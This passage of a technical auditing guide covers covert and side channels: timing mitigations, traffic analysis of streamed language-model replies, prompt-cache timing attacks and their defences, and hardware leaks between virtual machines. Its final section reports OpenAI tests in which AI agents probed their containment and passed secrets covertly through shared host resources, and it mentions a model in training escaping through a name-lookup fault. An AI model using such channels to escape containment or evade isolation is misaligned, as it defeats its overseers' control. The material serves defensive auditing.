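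This makes the method excellent for protecting model weights, but its guarantee is weaker for a key. The bound for the first eight hours is about 450 bits, more than enough to leak a 256-bit key, though actual leakage may be far lower. The method also slows the service a lot. After ten misses, the service releases only one reply every 10 seconds. A gentler penalty keeps the service faster but raises the bound. Askarov and colleagues show that a mitigator can meet any chosen bound if the operator accepts the loss of performance.

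The bound covers only the timing of one stream of replies. If A can open a thousand connections and each starts with a fresh schedule, the total limit is a thousand times higher. A can also still hide information in the text. *Language-based control and mitigation of timing channels* (Zhang, Askarov and Myers, 2012) builds predictive mitigation into a programming language. If the hardware meets stated assumptions, programs that pass the language's checks provably leak only a bounded amount through the timing an outsider can see.

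### Adding noise

Random delays are easier to add than a schedule, but they are less effective than they look. Suppose B's lookup takes 1 millisecond longer when A sends a 1, and the operator adds random delays with a standard deviation of 10 milliseconds. B can guess the bit correctly from one lookup only 52% of the time, assuming the delays follow a bell curve.

But B can repeat the lookup while A keeps sending the same bit. The average of *n* lookups has a standard deviation of

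*10 / √n* milliseconds.

After 400 lookups, the standard error of B's average is 0.5 milliseconds, half the difference B is looking for, and B guesses correctly 84% of the time. After 1,600 lookups, B is right 98% of the time. In Shannon's terms, each lookup still carries about 0.0018 bits, so at 1,000 lookups a second, the noise cuts the channel from 1,000 bits a second to about 1.8. Doubling the noise would only divide that rate by four, and no amount of noise would bring it to zero.

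The type of noise also matters. If the operator chooses delays uniformly between 0 and 34.6 milliseconds, the standard deviation is again 10 milliseconds, but a single very fast reply can now show B that A hasn't slowed the lookups. A slowed lookup always takes at least 1 millisecond longer than the minimum. If A hasn't slowed the lookups, B has about a 95% chance of seeing a reply faster than that within 100 tries.

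An attacker can average out added noise only if the secret stays the same across measurements. Noise therefore protects a secret that affects only one reply much better than it protects a key used for months, which gives the attacker plenty of time to measure.

Randomness can nearly close a channel if it replaces the signal instead of adding to it. Gligor gives the example of the channel through consecutive process numbers, which carries 10 to 500 bits a second in most systems. If the system picks unused numbers at random instead, the receiver can learn almost nothing from a new number about how many processes the sender has started. Gligor considers both the remaining rate and the overhead negligible.

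### Blurring the clock and slowing the channel

The operator can also make B's clock less accurate. Hu developed **fuzzy time** for the VAX security kernel, a system that let several virtual machines share one computer. Fuzzy time adds noise to every clock a program can use, including indirect ones. The kernel holds events, such as the completion of a disk operation, until its next tick, and the ticks come at random intervals. Gligor reports that this slowed the system by only 5 or 6%.

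Fuzzy time didn't close the channels. Trostle (1993) modelled a fuzzy-time system with the VAX kernel's average of 20 milliseconds between ticks and predicted a channel of roughly 50 bits a second, or about one bit per tick. He suggested countermeasures, including a redesigned scheduler. Vattikonda, Das and Shacham (2011), in *Eliminating Fine Grained Timers in Xen*, revisited fuzzy time for cloud computing, where programs can read a cycle counter directly from the processor.

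Making a clock coarser can reveal more information. Vasilikos and colleagues model a clock that shows the last multiple of its step. Suppose a task takes 2 or 3 milliseconds, depending on a secret. A clock with 2-millisecond steps shows 2 in both cases, but a clock with 3-millisecond steps shows 0 or 3, which reveals the secret. They proved that, if the system is deterministic, a coarser clock is safer when its step is a multiple of the old one. Even then, attackers have built finer clocks out of coarse ones by counting the operations they perform between ticks. Coarsening the clock also doesn't help against a remote attacker, who has their own clock.

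Delays slow a channel directly. For channels that rely on an error message, such as the full disk, Gligor recommends delaying the error. Ordinary programs seldom encounter such errors, so they lose little speed. The auditor must still calculate the remaining rate carefully. Suppose a write takes 10 milliseconds whether it succeeds or fails, which gives A up to 100 bits a second. The operator then delays each failure by one second. If A used success and failure equally often, the rate would fall to about 2 bits a second. But A can use failure for only about 3% of writes, and the formula for symbols of different lengths then gives 4.9 bits a second.

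The operator also has to choose where to put the delay. A delay in a function deep inside the system covers every operation that uses the function, but it has to be long enough for the fastest one, so it slows the others more than necessary. Gligor advises making delays adjustable, since the same channel may run faster on a new machine.

### The pump

Some networks have to send messages to a more secret network and confirm that they arrived. *Characterizing the Efficacy of the NRL Network Pump* (Gorantla, Kadloor and colleagues, 2012) explains that the secret side can signal through the timing of its acknowledgements, like the payroll program in the earlier example. Sending acknowledgements at fixed intervals would prevent this, but the intervals would have to be long enough for the slowest receiver.

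The US Naval Research Laboratory built a device called the Pump for this purpose. It sits between the networks, stores each message and sends the acknowledgement itself after a random delay. The delays vary around a moving average of how long the secret side has recently taken to accept messages. If the average covers the last 30 messages and the secret side takes 2 milliseconds instead of 1 for a single message, the average moves by only a thirtieth of a millisecond, and the random delays hide the change. The secret side has to keep up the slower pace for 30 messages to shift the average by the full millisecond.

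If the low side sends faster than the secret side receives for very long, the Pump's storage fills up. The low side can therefore still see a lasting change in the secret side's pace, which the secret side can use to signal slowly. In *The Pump*, Kang, Moskowitz and Chincheck say they designed it to minimise the threat without sacrificing performance and reliability. The Naval Research Laboratory makes a stronger claim in its product description, promising filtering "without leakage of information". An auditor should use the designers' more modest claim and ask how fast information can leak. Devices that clean network traffic in a data centre face a similar problem, covered in a later section.

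### Leaving the channel open

If nothing better is practical, the operator can limit how often anyone uses the resource and keep a log. The number of bits that can still leak depends on how many different results B can tell apart in each operation. If B may make one lookup every 10 seconds and can only tell fast from slow, the channel carries at most 0.1 bits a second. If B can distinguish 16 different delays, it carries up to 0.4. The operator must also apply the limit to all of B's accounts combined, or B can get round it by opening more.

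Logging may deter people from using a channel, but it doesn't narrow the channel. The log has to identify who changed the shared variable and who observed it. Gligor found that ordinary logs of the time recorded the operation and its outcome but not the variable. The same operation can often either change a variable or reveal its value, and several channels may use that operation, so the log may not show which party was the sender. Users can also disguise a transmission as innocent activity. Even a correct log doesn't usually show what leaked, because the sender can encrypt the information first. Gligor considered logging impractical for some timing channels.

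### When a remedy opens a new channel

Some remedies leak information themselves. Clearing a cache can leak through the time it takes, and a rate limiter can leak if A and B share it. If the operator allows the whole host 100 lookups a minute, A can use up part of the allowance, and B can count how many of its own lookups succeed before the first refusal. The count can be any number from 0 to 100, so it conveys up to log₂ 101, or 6.7 bits a minute. That is 0.11 bits a second with hardly any noise, twelve times the limit for the key in the sample entry. As with free disk space, the remedy is to give each project its own allowance.

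Dividing a resource can go wrong in a similar way. To avoid idle capacity, an operator may let the system move memory from A's share to B's whenever A needs less. B can then measure the size of its own share, which depends on A's demand. Gligor's adjustable delays would have the same defect if the system adjusted them automatically to the load. The auditor therefore has to add each remedy to the matrix and test it like any other new part of the system.

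## What does a model service reveal to eavesdroppers and other customers?

An eavesdropper can learn something about a conversation from the size and timing of the encrypted replies as they stream. If the service uses caching, another customer can also learn something from how soon their own replies start. Streaming and caching make a service feel faster, but they create these side channels.

### Why encrypted replies still leak

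A language model writes its reply one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Most services stream the reply, which means that they send each token, or a few together, as soon as the model has produced it. Each piece usually travels in its own encrypted record. TLS, the standard encryption for web traffic, hides the text but preserves its length:

*encrypted size = text size + constant*.

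If each record includes a constant 100 bytes of overhead, records of 105, 103 and 108 bytes contain 5, 3 and 8 bytes of text. In 2024, Weiss and colleagues used such lengths to reconstruct 27% of AI assistants' responses and infer the topic of 53%, according to *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026).

The time between records can also leak information. Many services use speculative decoding, in which the system predicts several tokens ahead and checks the predictions together. Predictable text then arrives in quick bursts, and surprising text arrives more slowly. Schneier on Security's *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs* reproduces the abstracts of two papers on this. In *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference*, Carlini and Nasr report that on open-source systems they could tell a conversation's topic, such as medical advice or coding help, with more than 90% precision. Their result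 was weaker on ChatGPT and Claude, where they could distinguish between specific messages or infer the user's language.

*When Speculation Spills Secrets* describes a test with 50 known prompts. At a low temperature (which keeps the model's word choice fairly predictable), an observer could identify the prompt more than 75% of the time with each of four speculation methods. At a higher temperature, accuracy ranged from 24% to 99.6%, depending on the method. Random guessing would be right 2% of the time.

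### Recognising a topic

*Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) tested whether an observer who can record encrypted traffic, but not decrypt or alter it, could identify conversations about one sensitive topic. The observer might be an internet provider, a government agency or someone on the same café Wi-Fi.

McDonald and Bar Or used a language model to write 100 versions of a question about the legality of money laundering, and sent each version 100 times to each of 28 commercially available models. For comparison, they also sent 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora once each. They inserted extra spaces at random so that a provider's cache wouldn't distort the timings. From each reply, they kept only the sizes of the records and the time between them.

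The researchers trained three kinds of classifier on these sequences: LightGBM, which combines many decision trees; an LSTM, a neural network that reads a sequence step by step; and a version of the language model BERT that reads sizes and gaps as if they were words. In each of five trials, they held back 20 of the 100 phrasings for testing.

**Recall** is the share of target conversations that the observer flags, and **precision** is the share of flagged conversations that are about the target topic. Flagging more conversations raises recall but usually lowers precision. **Average precision** summarises this trade-off by averaging the precision over all levels of recall. A perfect classifier scores 100%, and guessing would score about 50% in this test.

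The best classifier for each model scored above 97% on 17 of the 28 models. (The paper's text gives 98%, but its table shows only 13 models at that level.) Record sizes mattered most. For a typical model, the LSTM scored about 97% from sizes alone and about 71% from gaps alone. The best classifiers scored lower on Google's Gemini models (82% to 84%) and Amazon's Nova models (71% to 78%). Two of the Gemini models sent about 55 tokens per record, which may explain the lower scores on them. But one of the Nova models seems to have sent single tokens, so grouping tokens can't be the whole explanation.

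### Precision when the topic is rare

Almost half the conversations in this experiment were about money laundering, but hardly any would be on a real network. McDonald and Bar Or therefore projected the precision for a network with 10,000 other conversations for each one on the target topic. For 17 models, the projected precision was 100% at 5%, 10% and 20% recall. If a million conversations included 100 about money laundering, an observer at 20% recall would flag 20 of them and no other conversations. For eight models, the projected precision was still 100% at 50% recall.

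The data cannot support such precise figures, and McDonald and Bar Or advise a conservative reading. For several models, precision drops from 100% at 20% recall to 10.5% at 50% recall. One false alarm among about 2,340 background conversations would produce exactly this drop, so each test probably contained about that many. If so, 100% precision means only that the classifier raised no false alarms among about 2,340 conversations.

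With no false alarms in 2,340 cases, we can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/2,340, or 13 in 10,000. If the rate were that high and recall were 20%, then 10,000 background conversations and one on the topic would produce an average of 13 false alarms and 0.2 correct flags, a precision of 1.5%. Even if none of the 11,716 background questions had caused a false alarm, precision could still be as low as 7%. To show that at least half the flagged conversations were about the topic, the test would have needed about 150,000 background conversations without a false alarm.

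The background questions also covered many subjects, so the test doesn't show whether a classifier could tell money laundering from tax evasion. But a real observer could do better than these classifiers. When McDonald and Bar Or collected 121,111 conversations with one model, accuracy kept rising with the amount of training data. They also tested only single questions, and a longer conversation would give an observer more data.

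### Padding, batching and injected packets

McDonald and Bar Or tested three defences. Random padding adds text of random length to each piece. Batching sends several tokens together, so the observer sees fewer sizes and gaps. Packet injection adds fake packets of realistic sizes at random intervals. The table gives the average precision for GPT-4o mini, which they chose because it was highly vulnerable and hard to protect.

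| Defence | Without | With | What it costs or leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding | 97.5% | 92.9% | Leaves the timing and the approximate total length |
| Batches of five tokens | 98.2% | 94.8% | Leaves the size and timing of each batch, and text appears less smoothly |
| Packet injection | 98.1% | 93.3% | Doubles or triples the traffic |

Random padding does not hide the total length of a text, because the additions largely average out. Suppose a service adds between 0 and 15 bytes to each of 400 tokens. The padding totals about 3,000 bytes, with a standard deviation of about 92, so an observer who can count the records can still estimate the length of the text to within a couple of hundred characters.

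In a simulation, batches of five or more tokens removed most of the risk for most of the models tested. Packet injection reduced the score based on record sizes from 90% to 72% for xAI's Grok 3 mini, but did not reduce it for Gemini 1.5 Flash. Batching is not reliable in general, since the score was still 99% for two of Alibaba's models that already sent about four tokens per record.

The effect of a four- or five-point fall depends on how rare the topic is. McDonald and Bar Or didn't project precision for the defended services, but Microsoft's version of GPT-4o mini scored 93.4% without any defence in the main experiment, close to the defended scores in the table. Its projected precision was 100% at 5% recall. At 10% recall, the classifier raised its first false alarm, which cut projected precision to 2.3% and would make it nearly useless for mass surveillance.

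An observer can identify conversations on the topic much more reliably when watching one suspect than when watching a whole network. If one in ten of the suspect's conversations concerned the topic, about 96% of those flagged by the same classifier, at the same 10% recall, would be correct. McDonald and Bar Or think the leak that remains after padding is unlikely to be a practical risk with current methods. Their view is plausible for a whole network, but less so for a person already under suspicion.

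### Which providers changed their services

McDonald and Bar Or notified providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI made changes in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. OpenAI and Microsoft added a field of random length to each streamed piece, as the network company Cloudflare had done after the 2024 token-length work. Some other providers declined to act, and several never replied. The main results predate all these fixes, so an auditor can't use those results to judge the same services now.

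Many people also use models through third-party applications. In *NetEcho*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) examined seven common ways of deploying a model and found full defences in only one. Large vendors padded replies in their own chat applications, but most outside developers couldn't, because padding requires changes to the streaming protocol. Many services sent several tokens at a time, but operators kept the batches small because large ones make the text appear in jerks. Zhang and colleagues report that their classifiers still recognised the topics of medical and legal conversations about 90% of the time, and they claim that traffic still leaks information even when a service uses both padding and batching.

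### Models and tasks

Traffic can also reveal which model a customer uses and for what kind of work. Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, recorded 60,000 exchanges with ten models on their own server. A classifier identified the model about 96% of the time. The most informative feature was the size of bursts, which are unbroken runs of packets in one direction. Burst sizes alone revealed an estimated 3.02 of the 3.32 bits (log₂ 10) needed to identify one of ten equally likely models. Removing packet sizes or timings from the classifier's data hardly affected its accuracy, so a defence that hides only one of these would probably not conceal the model.

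The type of prompt was harder to infer. A classifier was trained on 48 prompts of six types, including code generation, mathematics and summarisation, and tested on 12 others. It identified the right type from the replies alone 67% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing. This score is probably a fairer guide to what an observer learns from a single unfamiliar prompt than the scores for rephrasings of one question.

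Pouryousef and colleagues also observed teams of AI agents that called a model over the network. About 85% of the time, a classifier could identify from the encrypted traffic which of ten kinds of task a team was doing. With traffic from only one agent, it was right 67% to 78% of the time, depending on how the team was organised.

The researchers measured these accuracies under favourable conditions. The classifier chose from a fixed list, and they gave it the start and end of each exchange. When they trained it on teams in which all agents talked to one another and tested it on teams with a central planner, or the other way round, accuracy fell from 83% to 52%. An observer of a real service might see a similar drop in accuracy whenever the operator changes the model, the serving software or the way agents work together.

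### How a cache reveals a prompt

A model must process the whole prompt before it can start its reply, which takes noticeable time when the prompt is long. The prefix cache can save part of this work because, in the models behind chat services, the calculation for each token depends only on that token and the ones before it. The service can therefore reuse the results for the first 2,000 tokens whatever comes after them, but not if a word at the beginning is different.

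If customers share the cache, one customer can test a guess about another's prompt by sending the guess and measuring the **time to first token**, the delay before the reply begins. A short delay suggests that the guess is right. A wrong guess rules out only one possibility, so the risk is greatest when the guesser already knows nearly all the text, such as a standard form with one name filled in.

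Sending the guess also puts it in the cache, so if the customer repeats the measurement, a fast reply may only reflect their own earlier prompt. They can't average out noise just by asking again, as they could with the delayed name lookups described earlier.

### An audit of 17 providers

*Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents a test for whether a provider caches prompts and who shares the cache. An API is the interface through which a customer's software sends prompts. The auditors use two accounts of their own, one as the victim and one as the attacker, so they need no help from the provider and don't touch anyone else's data.

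The hypothesis under test is that nothing the victim sends affects the time to first token of the attacker's later prompts. This is noninterference applied to a single observable quantity. The victim sends a prompt, and the attacker then sends one with the same beginning, which may produce a cache hit. The attacker also sends new prompts to produce misses. If the hypothesis is true, the two sets of times come from the same distribution.

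Each prompt was 5,000 random letters separated by spaces, which made each letter one token. No real customer would have sent such a prompt, so it couldn't already be in the cache. The probability that two of these prompts share their first 15 letters by chance is below 10⁻²⁵. All the prompts were also the same length in tokens, so length couldn't affect the times.

Gu and colleagues collected 250 times of each kind in random order and compared them with a two-sample test, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. Let *F(t)* be the share of replies that start within time *t*. The test statistic is

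*D = max [F_hit(t) − F_miss(t)]*, over all times *t*.

If 60% of possible hits but only 30% of misses start within 100 milliseconds, *D* is at least 0.3. The researchers set the probability of a false alarm at 10⁻⁸ and divided it further where they ran several versions of a test. With 250 timings of each kind, *D* has to reach roughly 0.27 to 0.28 for the test to report a cache. They tested 22 model interfaces at no more than four levels of sharing each, so the chance of any false alarm in the whole audit was below one in a million. With such a strict limit, the test can miss a cache that only occasionally speeds up a reply.

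The tests began with one account sending the same prompt repeatedly. Where this revealed caching, later tests used prompts that matched only in their first 95%, sent from the same account, then from two accounts in one organisation, and then from accounts in different organisations. The victim sent each prompt once, 5 times or 25 times. The most expensive version used about 34 million tokens and cost between $1.69 and $8.44 on the chat interfaces, so an auditor could afford to repeat it regularly.

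In September and October 2024, Gu and colleagues detected caching at 8 of the 17 providers. Seven of them shared a cache between unrelated customers on at least one interface: Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, OpenAI, Perplexity and Replicate. At OpenAI, the shared cache served a model that turns text into numerical representations for search. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku shared a cache only within each customer organisation. This matched the companies' documentation, which is good evidence that the audit works.

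DeepSeek's documentation also described a cache, and its replies included a count of the tokens taken from it, but the test found no difference in response times. A negative result from this audit therefore doesn't show that a provider has no cache.

Gu and colleagues gave the providers at least 60 days before publishing. At least five made changes, such as ending the sharing between organisations or correcting their documentation. OpenAI fixed the affected interface.

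Caching also revealed part of the design of OpenAI's text representation model, which the company hadn't disclosed. A shared beginning can be reused only if each token's calculation ignores later tokens, so the result indicated that the model was "decoder-only", like chat models. A separate cache for each customer wouldn't prevent this, because a customer can run the test on their own prompts.

Confirming a guess is much easier than reconstructing an unknown prompt. Gu and colleagues couldn't carry out a practical reconstruction because they couldn't reliably detect one additional cached token, and a single mistake ruins every later guess. *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (Chu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) lists two attacks with average success rates from 89% to 99%, using roughly 110 to 310 requests per token. Gu and colleagues object that one of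 these attacks ran locally without network delays, used knowledge of the likely prompts and cleared the cache between measurements. An outside customer might have some idea of the likely prompts but wouldn't have the other advantages.

### What it costs to separate customers

The simplest remedy is a separate cache for each user, with a fixed share of memory as in the earlier sandbox example.

**Cache salting** achieves the same separation in software. The service attaches a value, the salt, to each request and reuses stored results only between requests with the same salt. *CacheSolidarity* (Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues, 2026) reports that vLLM, a widely used open-source serving program, introduced this option after a public security warning in 2025. Salting is optional, and without it vLLM shares its cache among all users. An AI company that runs vLLM for its own agents therefore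 has to assign the salts itself, for example one per project. How much salting slows the service depends on who shares a salt. With one salt per user, the slowdown should be about the same as with separate caches.

Gu and colleagues expect separate caches to keep most of the speed benefit, because different users seldom send prompts with long identical beginnings. Chu and colleagues found that this depends on the traffic. In one set of chat logs, the reuse rate was 25% between users and 7% within a single user's prompts. In a set of longer conversations, the rates were 9% and 31%. Reuse between users will be much higher if an operator puts the same long instructions before every prompt.

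Chu and colleagues proposed **selective sharing** in a system called SafeKV. Every new cache entry starts private. Software checks its text in the background and shares the entry only if the text appears harmless. Simple rules check for patterns such as phone numbers, a small language model checks what the rules miss, and the main model classifies the doubtful cases, which make up less than 8% of requests. The table shows how much longer users waited for the first token than with a fully shared cache.

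| Model and workload | Separate caches | Selective sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B, prompts with realistic overlap | 2–9% | Not measured |
| Llama 2 70B, prompts with realistic overlap | 8–39% | Not measured |
| Qwen3 235B, long conversations | 50% | 12% |
| DeepSeek-R1, long conversations | 118% | 34% |

Separating customers' caches slows larger models more because reprocessing a prompt takes them more computation. But sharing only the operator's instructions can work as well as selective sharing methods such as SafeKV. When every prompt began with the same 8,192 tokens of instructions, this simpler policy was slightly faster than SafeKV. The operator writes the instructions, so they needn't contain any customer's data.

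In more than 94% of the periods observed in the researchers' tests, an attacker couldn't reliably tell cache hits from misses on sensitive prompts. SafeKV also has an alarm that makes an entry private again if its pattern of use looks suspicious, based on the number of different users divided by the number of hits. The paper is inconsistent about whether a high or a low ratio triggers the alarm. A single account that probes repeatedly lowers the ratio, while an attacker with many accounts can raise it, so an auditor should check which case the software detects.

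### Sharing up to the point of difference

CacheSolidarity, a system built by Pennas and colleagues, records which user created each cache entry and detects when others reuse it, without examining what the prompts mean. Suppose a support service puts standard instructions before each customer's details. When a second customer's prompt reuses the first customer's entries for the instructions, the system flags the last entry the two prompts share. Everyone can still reuse the instructions, but beyond the flagged entry a third customer can reuse only their own entries, so they can no longer test whether a name appears in someone else's prompt.

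Pennas and colleagues proved a conditional form of noninterference for this design. If two states of the cache differ only in the contents of other users' entries, an attacker's request produces the same pattern of hits and misses in both, provided that it doesn't hit the first entry of a prompt or any entry the system hasn't flagged yet. The attacker can therefore still succeed if the secret is at the start of the prompt, or if they are the first to reuse somebody's entries and guess correctly on the first try.

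On four collections of real prompts, these exceptions left about 4% of the prompts unprotected, compared with about 3% for SafeKV. The figure for correct first guesses comes from a language model that filled in hidden words, and it would be much higher for a secret with few possible values. If a form has a yes-or-no field and nobody else has used the form recently, one guess could reveal the answer, provided the timing difference is measurable. Pennas and colleagues acknowledge that only full separation is reliable where an operator needs absolute security.

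In return, CacheSolidarity stayed within 5–10% of the performance of a fully shared cache, averaged over five workloads. Compared with separate caches, it reused up to 70% more stored results and replied up to 30% faster. It also beat SafeKV in most tests, but the comparison may be unfair. SafeKV's code wasn't public, so Pennas and colleagues wrote their own version, and its checking model usually shared a processor with the main model. When the checker ran on a separate processor, SafeKV came much closer to CacheSolidarity.

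Commercial providers mostly separate customers by organisation or account instead of by individual user. According to Pennas and colleagues, OpenAI separates organisations, Azure separates subscriptions and Google separates projects. Anthropic used to separate organisations but now separates the workspaces within them. Employees who share one of these units may still be able to detect one another's prompts, so a company that handles confidential projects should give each project its own unit.

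### Whether a busy service hides the difference

Many of the results on caches come from servers with little other traffic. Pennas and colleagues measured how cache timing changes under heavier load. On a quiet server, cache hits were clearly faster than misses, especially for large models and prompts that shared a long beginning. As requests per second increased, waiting in the queue began to take longer than processing the prompt, and hits and misses became nearly indistinguishable. Faster processors also narrowed the gap, because they take less time to do the work that a cache hit skips.

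Heavy traffic is a better defence here than in most timing channels because a customer who repeats a measurement disturbs the cache, but the traffic has to stay heavy. CacheSolidarity adjusts its protection to the load, and stops isolating cache entries when the times for hits and misses overlap by more than a chosen threshold. In a ten-minute test, no attack succeeded with the threshold at about 60% or higher. An operator using this approach should test it during the quietest hours and with the largest model, because a threshold that works for one load and model may be too low for another.

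Gu and colleagues provide the best evidence about production services, because they measured live ones over the internet. Where they detected caching, the average precision for telling individual cache hits from misses was between 0.7 and 1.0, and mostly about 0.8, so ordinary traffic in 2024 didn't hide the difference. However, they used prompts of 5,000 tokens, and accuracy fell towards chance as prompts got shorter. For some OpenAI and Azure interfaces, they also had to send the victim's prompt 25 times, while a real victim might send it only once. The repeats may have been necessary because requests went to different servers with separate caches.

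The auditor should also read everything the service returns, because timing may not be the only way to detect a cache hit. DeepSeek's count of cached tokens was harmless because the company kept a separate cache for each user, as Gu and colleagues confirmed. If unrelated customers shared that cache, the count would directly reveal hits on one another's prompts, even in heavy traffic.

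## What can pass between isolated workloads on one machine?

A workload that runs its own code on a shared machine can time the hardware directly, including the caches and disks, whereas a customer of a model service can only time the service's replies. Operators isolate such workloads in virtual machines, which separate the software but leave much of the hardware shared.

### What virtual machines still share

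A program called a hypervisor gives each virtual machine its own memory, virtual disk and virtual network card, and stops it from reading anyone else's. MicroVMs are isolated in the same way. But virtual machines on one host usually share several resources:

- Processor caches. Each core has small caches of its own, and the cores share a larger one, the last-level cache. Many processors also run two programs at once on each core, a feature called simultaneous multithreading (SMT). Those two programs share even the core's own caches.
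- Memory. Each virtual machine has its own pages, but requests for them travel to the same memory chips.
- Storage queues. One drive handles everybody's reads and writes, like the disk in the earlier examples.
- Processor time. If the host has more virtual processors than real ones, they have to take turns.
- Accelerator links. Accelerators exchange data with the processor and with one another over links of limited capacity. Two workloads on different accelerators can compete for the same link.

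A network monitor can't detect a signal carried by any of these, because it records packets. When one program affects a cache and another detects the effect, no packet is sent.

The receiver still needs a way to get the data off the machine. If it is allowed internet access, it can send the data in its own traffic, and a monitor that watches only the sender will miss the transfer. To determine what a workload can leak, an auditor therefore has to check how both it and the other workloads on the machine can send data out.

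### How fast such a channel can be

The standard historical example is from 2017, when, according to Tom's Hardware, researchers showed at the NDSS security conference that two virtual machines in Amazon's cloud could communicate through a processor cache fast enough to carry an SSH connection. SSH is the usual program for logging in to a remote computer over an encrypted connection.

Setting up an SSH session typically takes a few thousand bytes. At 100 bits a second, 3,000 bytes would take four minutes, and SSH servers commonly end a login attempt after two. The channel was therefore almost certainly faster than 100 bits a second, the rate classed as "high" in the US criteria of 1985. It also had to be reliable, because SSH checks every message and drops the connection if one is corrupted. The researchers had evidently dealt with the noise from other activity in the commercial cloud.

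The 2017 result shows that a busy host isn't necessarily too noisy for a fast channel. It doesn't give an auditor a rate for today's machines, because processors and the way cloud companies allocate them have changed since then.

An accelerator link needs its own measurement, because the rate at which it can leak information depends on how quickly it responds to a change in load. Suppose an observer can tell once every millisecond whether a link is busy or idle. The channel then carries at most 1,000 bits a second. If the observer could do this every 10 microseconds, the limit would be 100,000 bits a second, and a terabyte of model weights would take about two and a half years to leak. Eight such links that didn't interfere with one another would shorten this to about four months. These rates are invented, but they show why an auditor shouldn't apply a figure measured on a disk or a processor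 cache to a link built to move data far faster.

Workloads on separate accelerators can still share the CPU that feeds them. Two attacks published in 2026 recover a model's text by observing CPU activity.

### Text recovered by a hostile host

A **confidential virtual machine** is meant to protect a workload from the owner of the host. The processor prevents the host's software from reading the virtual machine's memory. But the host still manages that memory and can observe which pages the virtual machine uses and when.

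Jo, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SparSEEty*, used this to recover both prompts and replies from a language model in a confidential virtual machine based on Intel's TDX. Most of a model's neurons are inactive for any given token. In the models the researchers profiled, the average neuron was active for between 1.5% and 26% of tokens. The serving program, PowerInfer, saves work by skipping the weights of inactive neurons, so the memory it reads depends on the text it is processing.

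The host therefore learns, for each token, which of the monitored neurons were active. For each position in the text, Jo and colleagues tried likely words in their own copy of the base model until one produced the same pattern.

Monitoring only 100 neurons, less than 0.03% of those in the relevant layers, was enough. Shannon's formula makes this plausible. Identifying one token from a vocabulary of 130,000 takes 17 bits. A neuron that is active for 10% of tokens provides up to 0.469 bits, so 100 of them could provide up to 47 bits if they were independent. Real neurons aren't independent, and the rarely active ones provide less, but 47 bits is well above the 17 needed.

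The recovered prompts and replies scored above 0.95 with every model and data set on BLEU, which compares the word sequences in two texts and equals 1 when the texts are identical. The attack still worked when the victim had customised the model with a small set of private extra weights, but it needed 400 neurons. Monitoring slowed the service by 3.7% to 7.2%, which a customer could easily mistake for ordinary variation.

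The attack requires control of the host and a copy of the base model, so it suits a service built on a published model better than one whose weights are secret. The serving program must also skip inactive neurons. The model in the experiment ran on CPUs, so the result doesn't show that services running entirely on GPUs leak in this way. However, the attacker doesn't need an account with the service and never has to send it a prompt.

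A dedicated host would not help here, because the attacker is the host. The direct remedy is to read the same weights for every token, which gives up the saving. Jo and colleagues cite a case where skipping inactive neurons cut a model's computation by 32%, so undoing that would take about 47% more computation than the faster version. They see a general conflict between efficiency and privacy, and call for rigorous study of the privacy risks of each new optimisation. Auditors should therefore revisit the matrix after any change that makes a model skip computation.

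### Text recovered by a neighbouring program

*Detokenization Leaks* (Weiss, Konstantinov and colleagues, 2026) assumes a much weaker attacker, an ordinary program running without special privileges on the victim's computer. Earlier cache attacks on language models depended on particular arrangements, such as memory shared between the processor and the graphics chip. This attack instead targets a component that every language model needs.

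A model outputs each token as a number, and a program called the detokeniser looks up that number in a table to find the corresponding text. The lookup happens on the CPU even if the model runs on a GPU. Different tokens occupy different places in the table, so each lookup affects the CPU's cache slightly differently. The table stays in the same place while the program runs, so the same token keeps leaving the same trace.

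The traces are ambiguous because many tokens affect the same parts of a small cache. The researchers grouped tokens with similar traces and trained a language model to turn the sequence of groups back into text. According to the paper, the recovered text preserves the meaning of the original. They tested the attack on general chat, medical questions and programming, using a laptop and a desktop computer, two serving programs and two models. They also demonstrated the whole attack on OpenClaw, a popular AI agent that people run on their own machines.

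The attacking program has to run on the same physical core as the detokeniser, which requires SMT. It must also be able to send its own prompts to the model, to learn which traces go with which text. Both programs must share one copy of the detokeniser's code in memory, which operating systems normally arrange.

Two virtual machines in a data centre would meet these conditions less often. They could share a core, but each usually has its own copy of the code, unless the host saves memory by merging identical pages. A neighbour might also lack access to the victim's model. The experiments therefore show a serious risk on personal computers and on machines where several users run programs side by side, but they don't show that the attack works between virtual machines.

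Switching off SMT removes the sharing that the attack depends on, but Weiss and colleagues cite a performance loss of 25% to 35%. To keep the same total output, an operator would need 33% to 54% more machines.

Changing the software might cost less. The detokeniser could read the whole table for every token, so that the memory it reads would no longer depend on the text. If the table takes up 4 megabytes and a processor core reads 10 gigabytes a second, this would add 0.4 milliseconds per token, or about 2% of the time for a model that writes 50 tokens a second. A server that produces 5,000 tokens a second for many customers would have to read 20 gigabytes a second, enough to keep two such cores busy.

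### OpenAI's agents as auditors

On 23 October 2026, OpenAI published tests in which AI agents searched its own containment for weaknesses. It had rebuilt that containment over the previous months, and had paused frontier training after a model in training found a way out through a name-lookup fault in September. In *Securing our frontier model training environment*, OpenAI notes that these research settings differ from those where customers use its released models, because a model in development may not have completed its safety training.

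Teams of agents tried to reach the live internet, cross an internal security boundary, and communicate with agents they were supposed to be isolated from. Their models included the forthcoming GPT-6 Astra Cyber and an unreleased internal model. Tom's Hardware reports that the agents had the infrastructure's source code, its configuration, and documents describing possible vulnerabilities. They worked on purpose-built, isolated copies of OpenAI's research systems, so a successful attack would not reach the real ones.

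The tests used hundreds of billions of tokens in total. A single agent writing 100 tokens a second would take more than 60 years to produce 200 billion, so few other operators could run a search on this scale.

For the communication tests, OpenAI put agents in separate microVMs on shared hosts and asked them to exchange synthetic secrets, made-up values with no use outside the test. The agents had no network connection to one another and no shared files they could write to, but they succeeded through four shared resources. The last column of the table gives general remedies, not necessarily the ones OpenAI chose.

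| Shared resource | Why the agents shared it | What would end the sharing |
|---|---|---|
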